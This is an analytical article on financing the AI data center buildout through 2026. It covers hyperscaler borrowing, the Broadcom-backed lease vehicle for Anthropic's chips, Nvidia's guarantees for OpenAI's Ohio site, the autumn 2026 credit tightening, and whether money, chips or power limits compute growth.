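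Comparing companies helps a little. Startups that depended on venture capital had to cut back, while hyperscalers with cash could expand, which suggests that the source of a company's money matters more than the level of interest rates. But hyperscalers also gained the most from ChatGPT, since they owned the data centers that were suddenly in demand. Some AI startups also did well during the venture slump. In September 2023, with the Fed's rate at its peak, Anthropic secured up to $4 billion from Amazon. That could mean that AI was attractive enough to draw investment despite tight money, or just that Amazon had plenty of cash.

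AI spending in this period is also consistent with S&P Global's finding that past investment booms continued through tighter monetary policy and reversed only when the next investment no longer earned more than it cost to finance. On this view, AI spending in 2023 was insensitive to interest rates because expected returns were far above the cost of capital. It would become sensitive if investors lowered their expectations, even if the Fed left rates unchanged.

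### From cash to bonds in 2025

In 2025 the hyperscalers began to borrow heavily, so their earlier behavior became a less reliable guide. By mid-November, Bank of America had counted $121 billion of new debt, including the money raised for Meta's Hyperion site. This was more than four times the recent yearly average (Edwards, 2025, *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt*). Tracy reports the same $121 billion as the bank's total for US corporate bonds in all of 2025, so the two counts probably don't cover exactly the same debt, but the increase is too large for this to matter much. Technology companies worldwide sold $428 billion of bonds that year, up from about $150 billion in 2023, according to State Street.

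The hyperscalers borrowed about $75 billion in September and October 2025, when the Fed was cutting rates (Quartz). Lower rates were probably not the main reason for this borrowing, though they may have encouraged it. In 2020, when the Fed's rate was close to zero for most of the year, the same companies sold only $40 billion of bonds (Fortune, 2026). They borrowed three times as much in 2025, at much higher rates, because their spending plans had grown.

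Most of these companies could still have paid for their 2025 capex from operating cash. Amazon's operations generated $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, against capex of $128.3 billion, though its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Meta had $43.6 billion of free cash flow, but it also spent $26.2 billion on buybacks and $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies. Bank of America's strategists judged that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could all cover their capex from operating cash, according to The DESK's *BofA*.

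Much of the borrowing was preparation for 2026. Meta (2026) reported that it raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025, which doubled its total to $58.7 billion. It bought back no shares that quarter, and its cash balance rose by $27.2 billion. In effect, it held most of the borrowed money as cash for 2026, when it planned to spend $115–135 billion on capex. Amazon also borrowed in 2025, and its cash and securities grew by $22 billion over the year.

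The $121 billion therefore overstates how much AI spending in 2025 depended on credit. It is better evidence of how much these companies expected to depend on credit later. Bank of America argued that they generated enough cash relative to their debt to comfortably borrow more (Ma, 2025, *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’*).

Bond investors had begun to charge the hyperscalers more by late 2025. Between September 1 and November 14, credit spreads widened by 0.48 percentage points for Oracle, 0.15 for Meta and 0.10 for Alphabet, Edwards reports. Bank of America attributed the increases to the surge in new bonds. They were small compared with the changes in the Fed's rate since 2022, but they came while the Fed was cutting. The hyperscalers' own borrowing had started to affect their borrowing costs, which had hardly been possible when they paid for data centers out of cash.

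## How a lab borrows more than it earns

Hyperscalers can borrow against decades of profits, which independent labs don't have. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan. The borrowers are separate companies, and Anthropic has agreed to rent what they buy.

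### Renting the chips

Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. Anthropic first committed to lease the equipment for five years. AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one transaction), then borrowed against that commitment. It buys the racks of chips, rents them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay its lenders. It holds only the racks, the lease and the debt, so its lenders know exactly what they can claim if Anthropic stops paying.

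Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside the asset manager Blackstone and several banks. The vehicle has very little money of its own. An Apollo affiliate put in $0.8 billion as the vehicle's shareholder, according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. Lenders are therefore covering about 98% of the cost, whereas they commonly cover 70 to 80% for data center buildings and power equipment.

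With so little shareholder money to absorb losses, the lenders limit their risk by releasing the loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If Anthropic defaulted early, the amount they had lent would roughly match the hardware they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Because they have already committed the money, tighter credit in 2027 shouldn't stop these deliveries, though it would make Anthropic's next deal harder.

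The lenders' main protection is a backstop from Broadcom, which covers two of the three classes of debt.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment after a default | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they have, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left after that. The deal lets Broadcom sell more chips without lending the $30 billion itself.

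### The value of Broadcom's backstop

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders. This gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders are also first in line to be repaid.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $32 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get their $30 billion back without Broadcom's help, and the B lenders would lose more than half of their money. Broadcom would have to pay only if the racks sold for less than $30 billion. So A2 would be safer than B even without the backstop, and its lenders would probably accept less than 8.5%. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to the A2 lenders.

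Even this upper bound is small compared with the cost of the chips. The three classes together carry an interest rate of roughly 6% a year. By the loan formula, repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% takes $8.2 billion a year, about a sixth of the annualized revenue Anthropic had reached by May 2026. At 8.5% it would take $8.8 billion a year, or 7% more. A lab whose revenue had grown fivefold in five months would probably have paid the higher rate.

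The backstop probably had more effect on how much lenders would supply. The A1 and A2 notes received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to Communications Today, which opened them to cautious buyers such as Athene, Apollo's insurance arm. Fewer investors wanted to rely on Anthropic alone, and B lenders paid only 98 or 99 cents per dollar of debt. 张 relays reports that some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts before the company filed to go public, and that others dropped out because the staged payments lowered their returns. Nobody knows whether lenders would have supplied the whole $34.5 billion at any interest rate without Broadcom.

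### Renting the buildings

Anthropic also needs data centers for the chips. Companies set up for five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The neocloud Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three-quarters of what a site typically costs without its computing hardware.

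The developer TeraWulf is building 378 megawatts at Lake Mariner with $3.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease and starts paying rent as each building is finished. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Lake Mariner's lenders charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, even though Google's credit is at least as good as Broadcom's. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on a building begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building, and Epoch AI thinks the risk of construction delays is one reason for the higher rate.

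### Whether finance is the limit

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to immediately limit the growth of frontier compute. If lenders would supply nearly $50 billion for a plan Anthropic made when it was still small, they should lend more to labs with higher revenue. Each loan Anthropic repays on time would also make the next one easier to assess. When Broadcom (2026) announced the chip deal in June, it called the deal the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028.

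Comparing $50 billion of debt with $9 billion of revenue exaggerates the risk the lenders took. Broadcom announced the chip deal, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the debt, on June 9. By then Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. Epoch AI writes that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before the revenue jumped, but 张 reports that as late as March Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of offering this kind of guarantee. The deals are good evidence that lenders will finance a lab after its revenue jumps, but weaker evidence that they will do so beforehand.

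Epoch AI also published its study in August, before lenders to AI projects became more cautious in the autumn. One large deal since then supports its conclusion. On October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for another set of Broadcom chips for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The structure is similar, and Broadcom's support equals the portion with first claim on the assets, which is about $43.5 billion according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

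This leaves about $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, without Broadcom's protection, compared with 13% in June. Lenders' direct exposure to Anthropic has therefore grown much faster than the deals. However, Blackstone is the sole provider of only the "committed portion" of the lower-ranking debt, which suggests the rest may still have needed buyers.

Other labs may find it harder to borrow. Anthropic is a favorable case because its revenue grew quickly just as it needed the money. OpenAI is also large and growing, but Gardizy reported in *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that its chip deal ran into trouble over $18 billion of financing. A smaller lab with slower growth would offer lenders less rent to rely on and might not find a supplier willing to back it.

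### How much the guarantors can promise

Even for Anthropic, most of the debt depends on another company's promise, and that company's own lenders and shareholders will object if it promises too much. Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May. Its support for the two Anthropic deals could cost up to about $72 billion, more than all of that debt. S&P called the June guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. KSL reports that Moody's, another rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would increase if it made several such deals in a short time.

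Broadcom would lose the full amount only if Anthropic defaulted early and the chips turned out to be nearly worthless, and its exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays. But Broadcom's plans are far larger than these two deals. On the June terms, backing 20 gigawatts would expose it to losses of roughly $500 billion. Few of the five-year leases would be close to paid off by the end of 2028, so Broadcom couldn't count on old guarantees expiring in time to offset new ones. To reach 20 gigawatts, it would need lenders to accept much less protection or other companies to share the risk.

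Nvidia's support for AI labs has already met resistance from investors. Nvidia explains in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it helps many labs secure sites because they are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". The largest site is the SoftBank-backed campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease from the developer, SB Energy, for up to 20 years. In July, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on news that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the project (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). By mid-August, Nvidia had reduced the figure to less than $120 billion, and the guarantee it signed is capped at $105 billion.

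An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) that the risk to Nvidia's balance sheet had made investors "very nervous". But most of the cut came from covering less of the site. Nvidia (2026) backed the first 4.25 gigawatts and kept an option on the remaining 3.75, which have no guarantee yet. If the original $250 billion was for all eight gigawatts, the guarantee per gigawatt fell by a fifth, from about $31 billion to $25 billion. The first 800 megawatts of OpenAI's site should become available in 2028.

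Nvidia also negotiated terms that make it less likely to pay. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as the data centers open, and covers only the site and its power. OpenAI must still find the money for the chips. Nvidia expects each generation of these chips to bring it $150–200 billion of revenue, which helps explain why it is willing to take the risk.

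Nvidia argues that it could find another tenant because so many companies use its chips. This is plausible if OpenAI fails because a competitor has overtaken it, since that competitor would need the capacity. It is much less plausible if OpenAI fails because demand for AI has fallen short. Rents would be lower across the industry, Nvidia would be selling fewer chips, and a bankrupt OpenAI could repay little of what it owed. Lenders would call on the guarantee just when Nvidia was least able to afford it. Broadcom's backstop has the same weakness.

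Nvidia can easily carry the risk for now. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the maximum for all its guarantees at $118 billion, close to the $115.8 billion of revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. But the total has grown fast. According to The State of AI, Nvidia's first such guarantee, disclosed in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, was capped at $860 million, and the maximum for all of them was $3.5 billion two quarters later. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, has said Nvidia will remain selective about further guarantees, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

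Lenders also can't be sure how much a guarantor has already promised. Campbell and Pau pointed out in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom's June announcement didn't spell out its backstop, although the company later gave the $29 billion limit in a filing. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, warned in October that hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows. Some back large data center projects or smaller AI companies, and these obligations may be missing from both their disclosures and the deals S&P rates.

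Habib had no estimate of the amount and saw no need to change any ratings, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Hidden guarantees could let labs borrow more than lenders would allow if they knew the total. Lenders might then find out all at once and cut back on new loans to every project that depends on the same few guarantors.

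In August, Nvidia and six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, launched platforms that aim to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computing. In July, staff at the US securities regulator had concluded that some data center debt is exempt from a rule that makes sponsors keep part of the risk. The exemption makes it easier to pass that risk to other investors. How much the platforms add to lending will depend on whether investors accept the labs' own credit or keep asking for a chipmaker's guarantee. The $19.5 billion of unprotected debt in October's deal suggests that some investors will accept a lab's own credit, at least Anthropic's.

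## The tightening of AI credit in autumn 2026

AI borrowers could raise money easily at the start of summer 2026. In June the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave will use. Comparable debt had cost 10% the previous November (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). AI-related borrowers worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June, the most of any month that year, but only $23 billion in September. In October the price of CoreWeave's own bonds fell so far that they yielded more than 15%. That autumn was the first serious test of whether lenders could slow data center construction.

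### September's fall in borrowing

The Financial Times reported the drop in AI debt issuance from $113 billion to $23 billion, and Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back*, cited it as a sign that investors were tiring of AI debt. Morgan Stanley called it a pause, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. AI borrowers had issued $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and the hyperscalers had done much of their borrowing in the first half. Issuance had also been lower than September's in one earlier month that year.

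The mix of borrowers supports Morgan Stanley's view. Investment-grade companies sold no AI bonds in the US market in September, while the Japanese technology investor SoftBank sold about $10 billion of high-yield bonds. If lenders had been turning away from AI, the riskier borrowers should have lost access first. The safer ones probably chose to wait, since they had plenty of money and long-term interest rates were rising fast. Amazon, for one, had no trouble selling £4.25 billion of bonds in Britain that month.

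Lenders were becoming choosier about individual data centers, though. All four high-yield data center bonds sold between July and the end of September were priced below face value, compared with three of the ten sold in the previous twelve months, 董 reports. CleanSpark, the bitcoin miner building for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount cost it about $35 million up front, and it also had to promise to repay some of the debt in installments before maturity. In the past, a tenant as creditworthy as Meta would have been enough to reassure buyers.

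Banks had a more serious problem with an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico that Oracle will rent. Banks that arrange a loan this large usually sell most of it to other investors. Santander and Jefferies were among those struggling to sell it, and traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, according to *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026). Selling all of it at 90 cents would have lost the banks $1.8 billion, before counting their fees. Buyers worried about construction delays, the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debts.

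Late that month Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from part of a contract. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if delays pushed back the planned 2028 opening, but said it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. People familiar with the loan thought Oracle would owe the rent even if the power never arrived. But lenders to other projects began reading their own contracts more closely.

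### October's sell-off

In April, CoreWeave issued $2.75 billion of bonds that pay 9.75% a year. On October 14 they traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price earns about 12% a year in interest, and repayment of the full dollar at maturity raises the yield above 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day but recovered some of the loss after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company.

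The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years rose from about 5.5% of the insured amount at the end of June to 8.8% on October 12. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the October price implies roughly a one-in-two chance of default within five years. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. CoreWeave said its signed contracts more than covered its debts.

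The fall in CoreWeave's bond prices did not raise the interest it pays on existing debt. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of that debt costs about 7% because lenders can rely on contracts with highly rated customers. Investors want 15% to lend to CoreWeave without that security, and it needs such loans to pay for some of its next data centers. Borrowing another $2.75 billion at 15% instead of 9.75% would add about $144 million a year in interest. CoreWeave would also have to refinance its old bonds at the higher rate if the rate hadn't fallen by the time they came due.

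Shareholders grew cautious too. Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a stock market listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. OpenAI had sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October, and on October 30 the Financial Times reported that it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, adds that the first stage would probably raise less than the new target.

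The missing $10 billion is about what it costs to own and power a one-gigawatt data center for a year, on the assumptions used earlier, so OpenAI would lose a significant amount of compute if nothing replaced it. But investors were mainly disputing the price. The original $30 billion would have bought them only about 2% of the company, so OpenAI could probably have raised more by accepting a lower valuation.

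Also on October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, which showed that doubts had reached the strongest borrowers. The agency kept the rating at AA-, its fourth-highest, but the negative outlook means it might lower the rating within two years, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). A one-step cut would still leave Meta's rating far above high-yield.

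S&P warned that Meta's debt could exceed one year's earnings, the limit for its current rating, as early as 2027. In 2025 its debt was about 0.1 times earnings. Most of the increase comes from data center leases, which S&P counts as debt, so Meta can't avoid the limit by renting. S&P forecasts capex of $140 billion in 2026, more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028, and negative free cash flow totaling $132 billion over the three years (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*).

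S&P is more worried about Meta than about its rivals because, unlike them, it has no large business renting compute to labs and other companies. Meta has to earn back its AI spending through better advertising and new AI products, and S&P can't tell when those will cover their costs. Meta replied that the spending was already increasing engagement and advertisers' returns. If Meta's debt rises past S&P's limit, the company may have to spend less than planned, earn more or sell shares to keep its rating.

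### Borrowing picks up again

Large borrowers were raising money again before October ended. The $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, announced on October 26, was almost three times September's total for all AI debt, although that total may exclude private deals like this one. Technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars more that week, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Amazon also announced that it would arrange up to $80 billion of financing secured on the hardware it buys.

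In early November Oracle, the weakest of the hyperscalers, sold $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of debt. It later said it had all the money it needed for its current round of construction, including its work for OpenAI (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). Part of that money comes from Oracle's suppliers. Most of its newer contracts should need little further capex from Oracle, because customers will pay in advance or supply their own hardware.

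Oracle's debt carried interest of 7% to 8.5%. The top of that range is slightly above what the average high-yield borrower would have paid in mid-October, even though Oracle still has an investment-grade rating. Its return to the market is good evidence that a hyperscaler can still raise money for contracts it has already signed, but weaker evidence that Oracle could afford another expansion of the same size on these terms.

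Borrowing costs in the wider market barely reacted. By Brill's figures, average investment-grade spreads were still narrow at the end of November. In mid-October the average high-yield spread was 3.16 percentage points, while the spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen from 9.04 points in May to 12.67. CoreWeave is rated above CCC, but its bonds were trading as if it were rated CCC or lower. Investors were singling out the companies they thought most likely to run out of money.

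The hyperscalers were under some strain that these averages don't show. Their spreads widened by about 0.25 percentage points between the start of 2026 and the end of September, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade companies as a whole. The cost of insuring Oracle's, Nvidia's and Meta's debt reached record highs in October. 徐 reports that spreads on technology bonds were nevertheless near their lowest since 2000, and that Goldman Sachs's credit strategists had raised their forecast of hyperscaler borrowing.

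Neoclouds did not share in the recovery. One of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 16% in early November, according to a CNBC report cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) notes that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November, but that AI shares rallied at the end of the month. By early December, the strongest companies could borrow large sums at somewhat higher rates, while the weakest could do so only at rates that few data centers would earn enough to cover.

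Morgan Stanley's description of a pause has therefore been accurate for the hyperscalers but not for neoclouds. Even for the hyperscalers, its accuracy may depend on interest rates. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, warned that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stayed at their autumn level for more than a quarter or two.

### Why lenders run out of room

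Banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry so that a single failure can't ruin them. A bank at its limit can't make another loan at any interest rate until it sells an existing one or pays someone else to take on part of the risk. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told 金融界's source that his bank was close to its limit and that selling a loan or passing on its risk could take five months.

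The time a bank takes to sell its loans matters as much as its limit on holding them. Suppose a bank will hold at most $10 billion of data center loans. If it can sell each loan two months after making it, it can lend $60 billion a year. If selling takes five months, it can lend only $24 billion, even though its limit and its opinion of AI haven't changed. This is why the unsold Project Jupiter loan affected other developers. The banks had to either sell it at a loss or keep it on their books, which left them less room to lend to other projects.

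Insurers had been covering part of banks' possible losses on these loans. But months before the October sell-off, some insurers said in a survey by the broker Willis Towers Watson that they had reached or were close to their own limits for data centers.

Fund managers have similar limits, and AI projects use them up quickly because so many rely on the same few companies. When S&P changed its outlook on Meta, it also changed its outlook on two separate companies that had borrowed to build Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas. An investor who held both sets of bonds was in effect exposed to Meta through each. PIMCO had put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. Schmedders writes that it had sold about half of each by late October. The buyers took on roughly $14 billion of debt, which presumably left them with less room for new projects.

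A chipmaker's guarantee has helped labs borrow, but it does little about this problem. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, expects developers will still find highly rated companies to back their projects but may struggle to find investors who want more exposure to those companies. Citadel Securities was not predicting a credit crunch.

Safer bonds have also become more attractive. The best-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% in October, according to Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley. An investor who wants about 7% a year no longer has to risk money on an unfinished site and an inexperienced developer. Investment-grade technology bonds yielded about 6%, about 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Much of that increase probably came from higher Treasury yields, so rising government borrowing costs can draw money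 away from the riskiest AI projects even if investors are no more pessimistic about AI.

Some investors are waiting because they know that AI companies will sell far more bonds over the next few years, and bonds bought today may fall in price when the next batch arrives at a higher yield. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained that banks and borrowers don't mind if this happens, and asked who would want to buy first. Brill is also holding back cash to invest as prices fall. If enough investors wait, they will help push prices down.

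### Higher prices and outright refusals

Credit tightened in autumn 2026 mostly through higher borrowing costs. To attract investors to a $5 billion loan for Volta Infrastructure Holdings, a neocloud, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest, which pushed the yield above 11%. By late October, at least 18 high-yield data center loans and bonds had double-digit yields. As of the end of September, no borrower had withdrawn a major deal, and developers were accepting the higher cost because they wanted to open their sites as soon as possible.

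A high enough interest rate has the same effect as a refusal to lend. Data center landlords often sign leases that fix the rent for many years, so they can't pass higher interest costs on to tenants. Suppose a landlord owes $1 billion and collects $80 million a year in rent after running costs. It keeps $30 million after interest at 5%, $10 million at 7%, and nothing at 8%. Campbell says bonds backed by data center rents become much harder to sell as borrowing costs approach 8%. Sales of bonds backed by data center rents and mortgages had reached about $22 billion for the year by October, barely matching the same period of 2025, while AI borrowing as a whole had more than doubled.

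Lenders have also turned down some deals regardless of the interest rate, usually because of the contract or the site. One hedge fund rejected a data center after finding that a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. The investment firm KKR has been avoiding remote sites because they would be hard to reuse once the lease ended. Its competitor Carlyle passed on several recent deals to avoid having too much money in one industry. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks, which had helped arrange more than $60 billion of loans for Oracle-linked projects, also became more cautious.

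Developers can often find another lender when one refuses, and there is little direct evidence so far that credit rationing has left any of them without a lender. But a developer that fails to raise money for an unannounced site has no reason to publicize it, so there could be many more failures than the few that are known.

Exit clauses are especially important because they turn construction problems into credit problems. Parekh (2026) writes in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. A lender to that project has to judge whether the builders and the power company will finish on time, as well as whether Anthropic can pay. Charging more interest wouldn't help the lender much if Anthropic left and the developer had no income.

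### What was delayed, and why

Money was the main reason for the postponed share sales, but the best-documented problems at data centers themselves began with power.

| Project or sale | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Oracle sought relief from rent in case the 2028 opening slips | Power |
| Nscale's first UK data center, in Loughton | Microsoft withdrew as the main customer | Power: no grid supply expected until the 2030s |
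| Firmus's stock market listing | Shelved | Money |
| SB Energy's stock market listing | On hold | Money |
| OpenAI's funding round | Target cut by a third | Money |

Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft hasn't changed and that it is looking at other sites and power sources for the UK project.

By mid-October 2026, the regulatory data company RegLayer had counted at least 47 large US data center projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. The count can't be used to measure the effect of the autumn's tightening because it includes the months when credit was easy, when local opposition and refused grid connections were already holding up projects.

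The causes also reinforce one another. A late power supply led to Oracle's notice, which in turn led to stricter terms for unrelated borrowers. CNBC linked the further rise in CoreWeave's bond yield in November to new political obstacles to data centers. A lender who sees one site stuck without a permit or a grid connection will ask for more protection at the next one, even if that site has both.

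The tightening is more likely to reduce compute in 2028 and beyond than in 2027, because much of the money for sites and chips due in 2027 was already committed. SB Energy, which is building the Ohio campus for OpenAI, needs $174 billion to deliver on its contracts and has not yet completed a data center. Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for a planned five gigawatts, according to its chief executive. Both companies will have to raise money from lenders and shareholders many more times before those sites are finished.

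## Whether money, chips, power or building time sets the pace

Tighter credit slows frontier AI only if money limits how much companies can build. Suppose a company wants to build as much data center capacity as it can, and it has enough power for 10 gigawatts and enough money for 14. It builds 10, because power is the binding constraint. If lenders cut its funding by 20%, it can still afford 11.2 gigawatts, so it still builds 10. Only a cut of more than about 29% would reduce what it builds. After a 40% cut, for example, it could afford only 8.4 gigawatts, so it would build 1.6 gigawatts less.

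Real limits are less rigid. A company with money to spare can buy its own generators or outbid a rival for a site that already has power, so even the 20% cut might set it back. The limits also differ between companies. A hyperscaler with plenty of cash may be waiting for a grid connection while a neocloud with a connected site can't find a lender.

Idle resources can help identify the binding constraint. Finished buildings without chips suggest a chip shortage, and chips in storage suggest a shortage of power or buildings. If money were the limit, developers would be able to get permits, power and chips but not the funding to pay for them. In late 2026, the evidence mostly suggests that physical limits constrain the hyperscalers and the largest labs, while money constrains neoclouds and smaller developers.

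### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

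A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the slower growth. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so chipmakers could have sold more if they could have made more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. The processors themselves were not a bottleneck. The rise in memory prices in 2026 suggests that memory is still scarce.

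Chip output can rise quickly, though. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, because the newer TPUs are also more powerful.

During a chip shortage, tighter credit has less effect on the total amount of compute. If a neocloud can't pay for its order, a hyperscaler further back in the queue can take the chips, and the total stays the same. The total falls only if buyers cut so many orders that the queue disappears.

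### Power and local opposition

Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in March 2026, with another 36 under construction, and that announced plans could add as much as 200 by 2032. Developers can spend several years securing grid capacity, transmission lines and permits, and he considers electricity the binding constraint in many places.

The power shortage is local, however. A lab can train a model far from its users, so developers can build training sites wherever they find power. Labs can also get capacity from several developers, as Anthropic did for its 2025 plan. Epoch AI stresses that undeveloped land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, finished grid studies and permits.

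Some of the scarce sites with power belong to small developers that depend on borrowed money, so a credit shock could still slow AI during a power shortage. If lenders stopped lending to those developers, their sites could stand unfinished while hyperscalers waited for power elsewhere. A hyperscaler could take over such a site, but negotiating the deal and adapting the design would take time.

Politics may restrict construction further. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, and that voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. It is too early to say how many gigawatts this will block, and the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027.

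Two days after the vote, OpenAI repeated an earlier promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to use less power when the grid is under strain, publish its plans before construction starts, and provide financial assurances that protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project. OpenAI wants lawmakers to require AI companies to make some of these commitments. Such commitments may help companies win permission to build, but they raise the cost of a site before it earns anything. A hyperscaler can easily provide a financial assurance, but a developer with a weak credit rating may have to pay a lot for one. Local opposition could therefore make money a tighter constraint for companies that already find it hard to borrow.

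Physical limits already seem likely to slow frontier AI in 2027. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions reports that less new capacity will come online over the next year than companies had expected, and distinguishes capacity a lab has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. Power problems also caused many of the project delays in autumn 2026.

Money is closer to being the limit than it used to be, even for the strongest companies, now that the hyperscalers' capex takes up nearly all of their operating cash flow. In the opening example, this would be like the capacity that money can pay for falling from 14 gigawatts toward the 10 that power allows.

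### Why larger projects take longer

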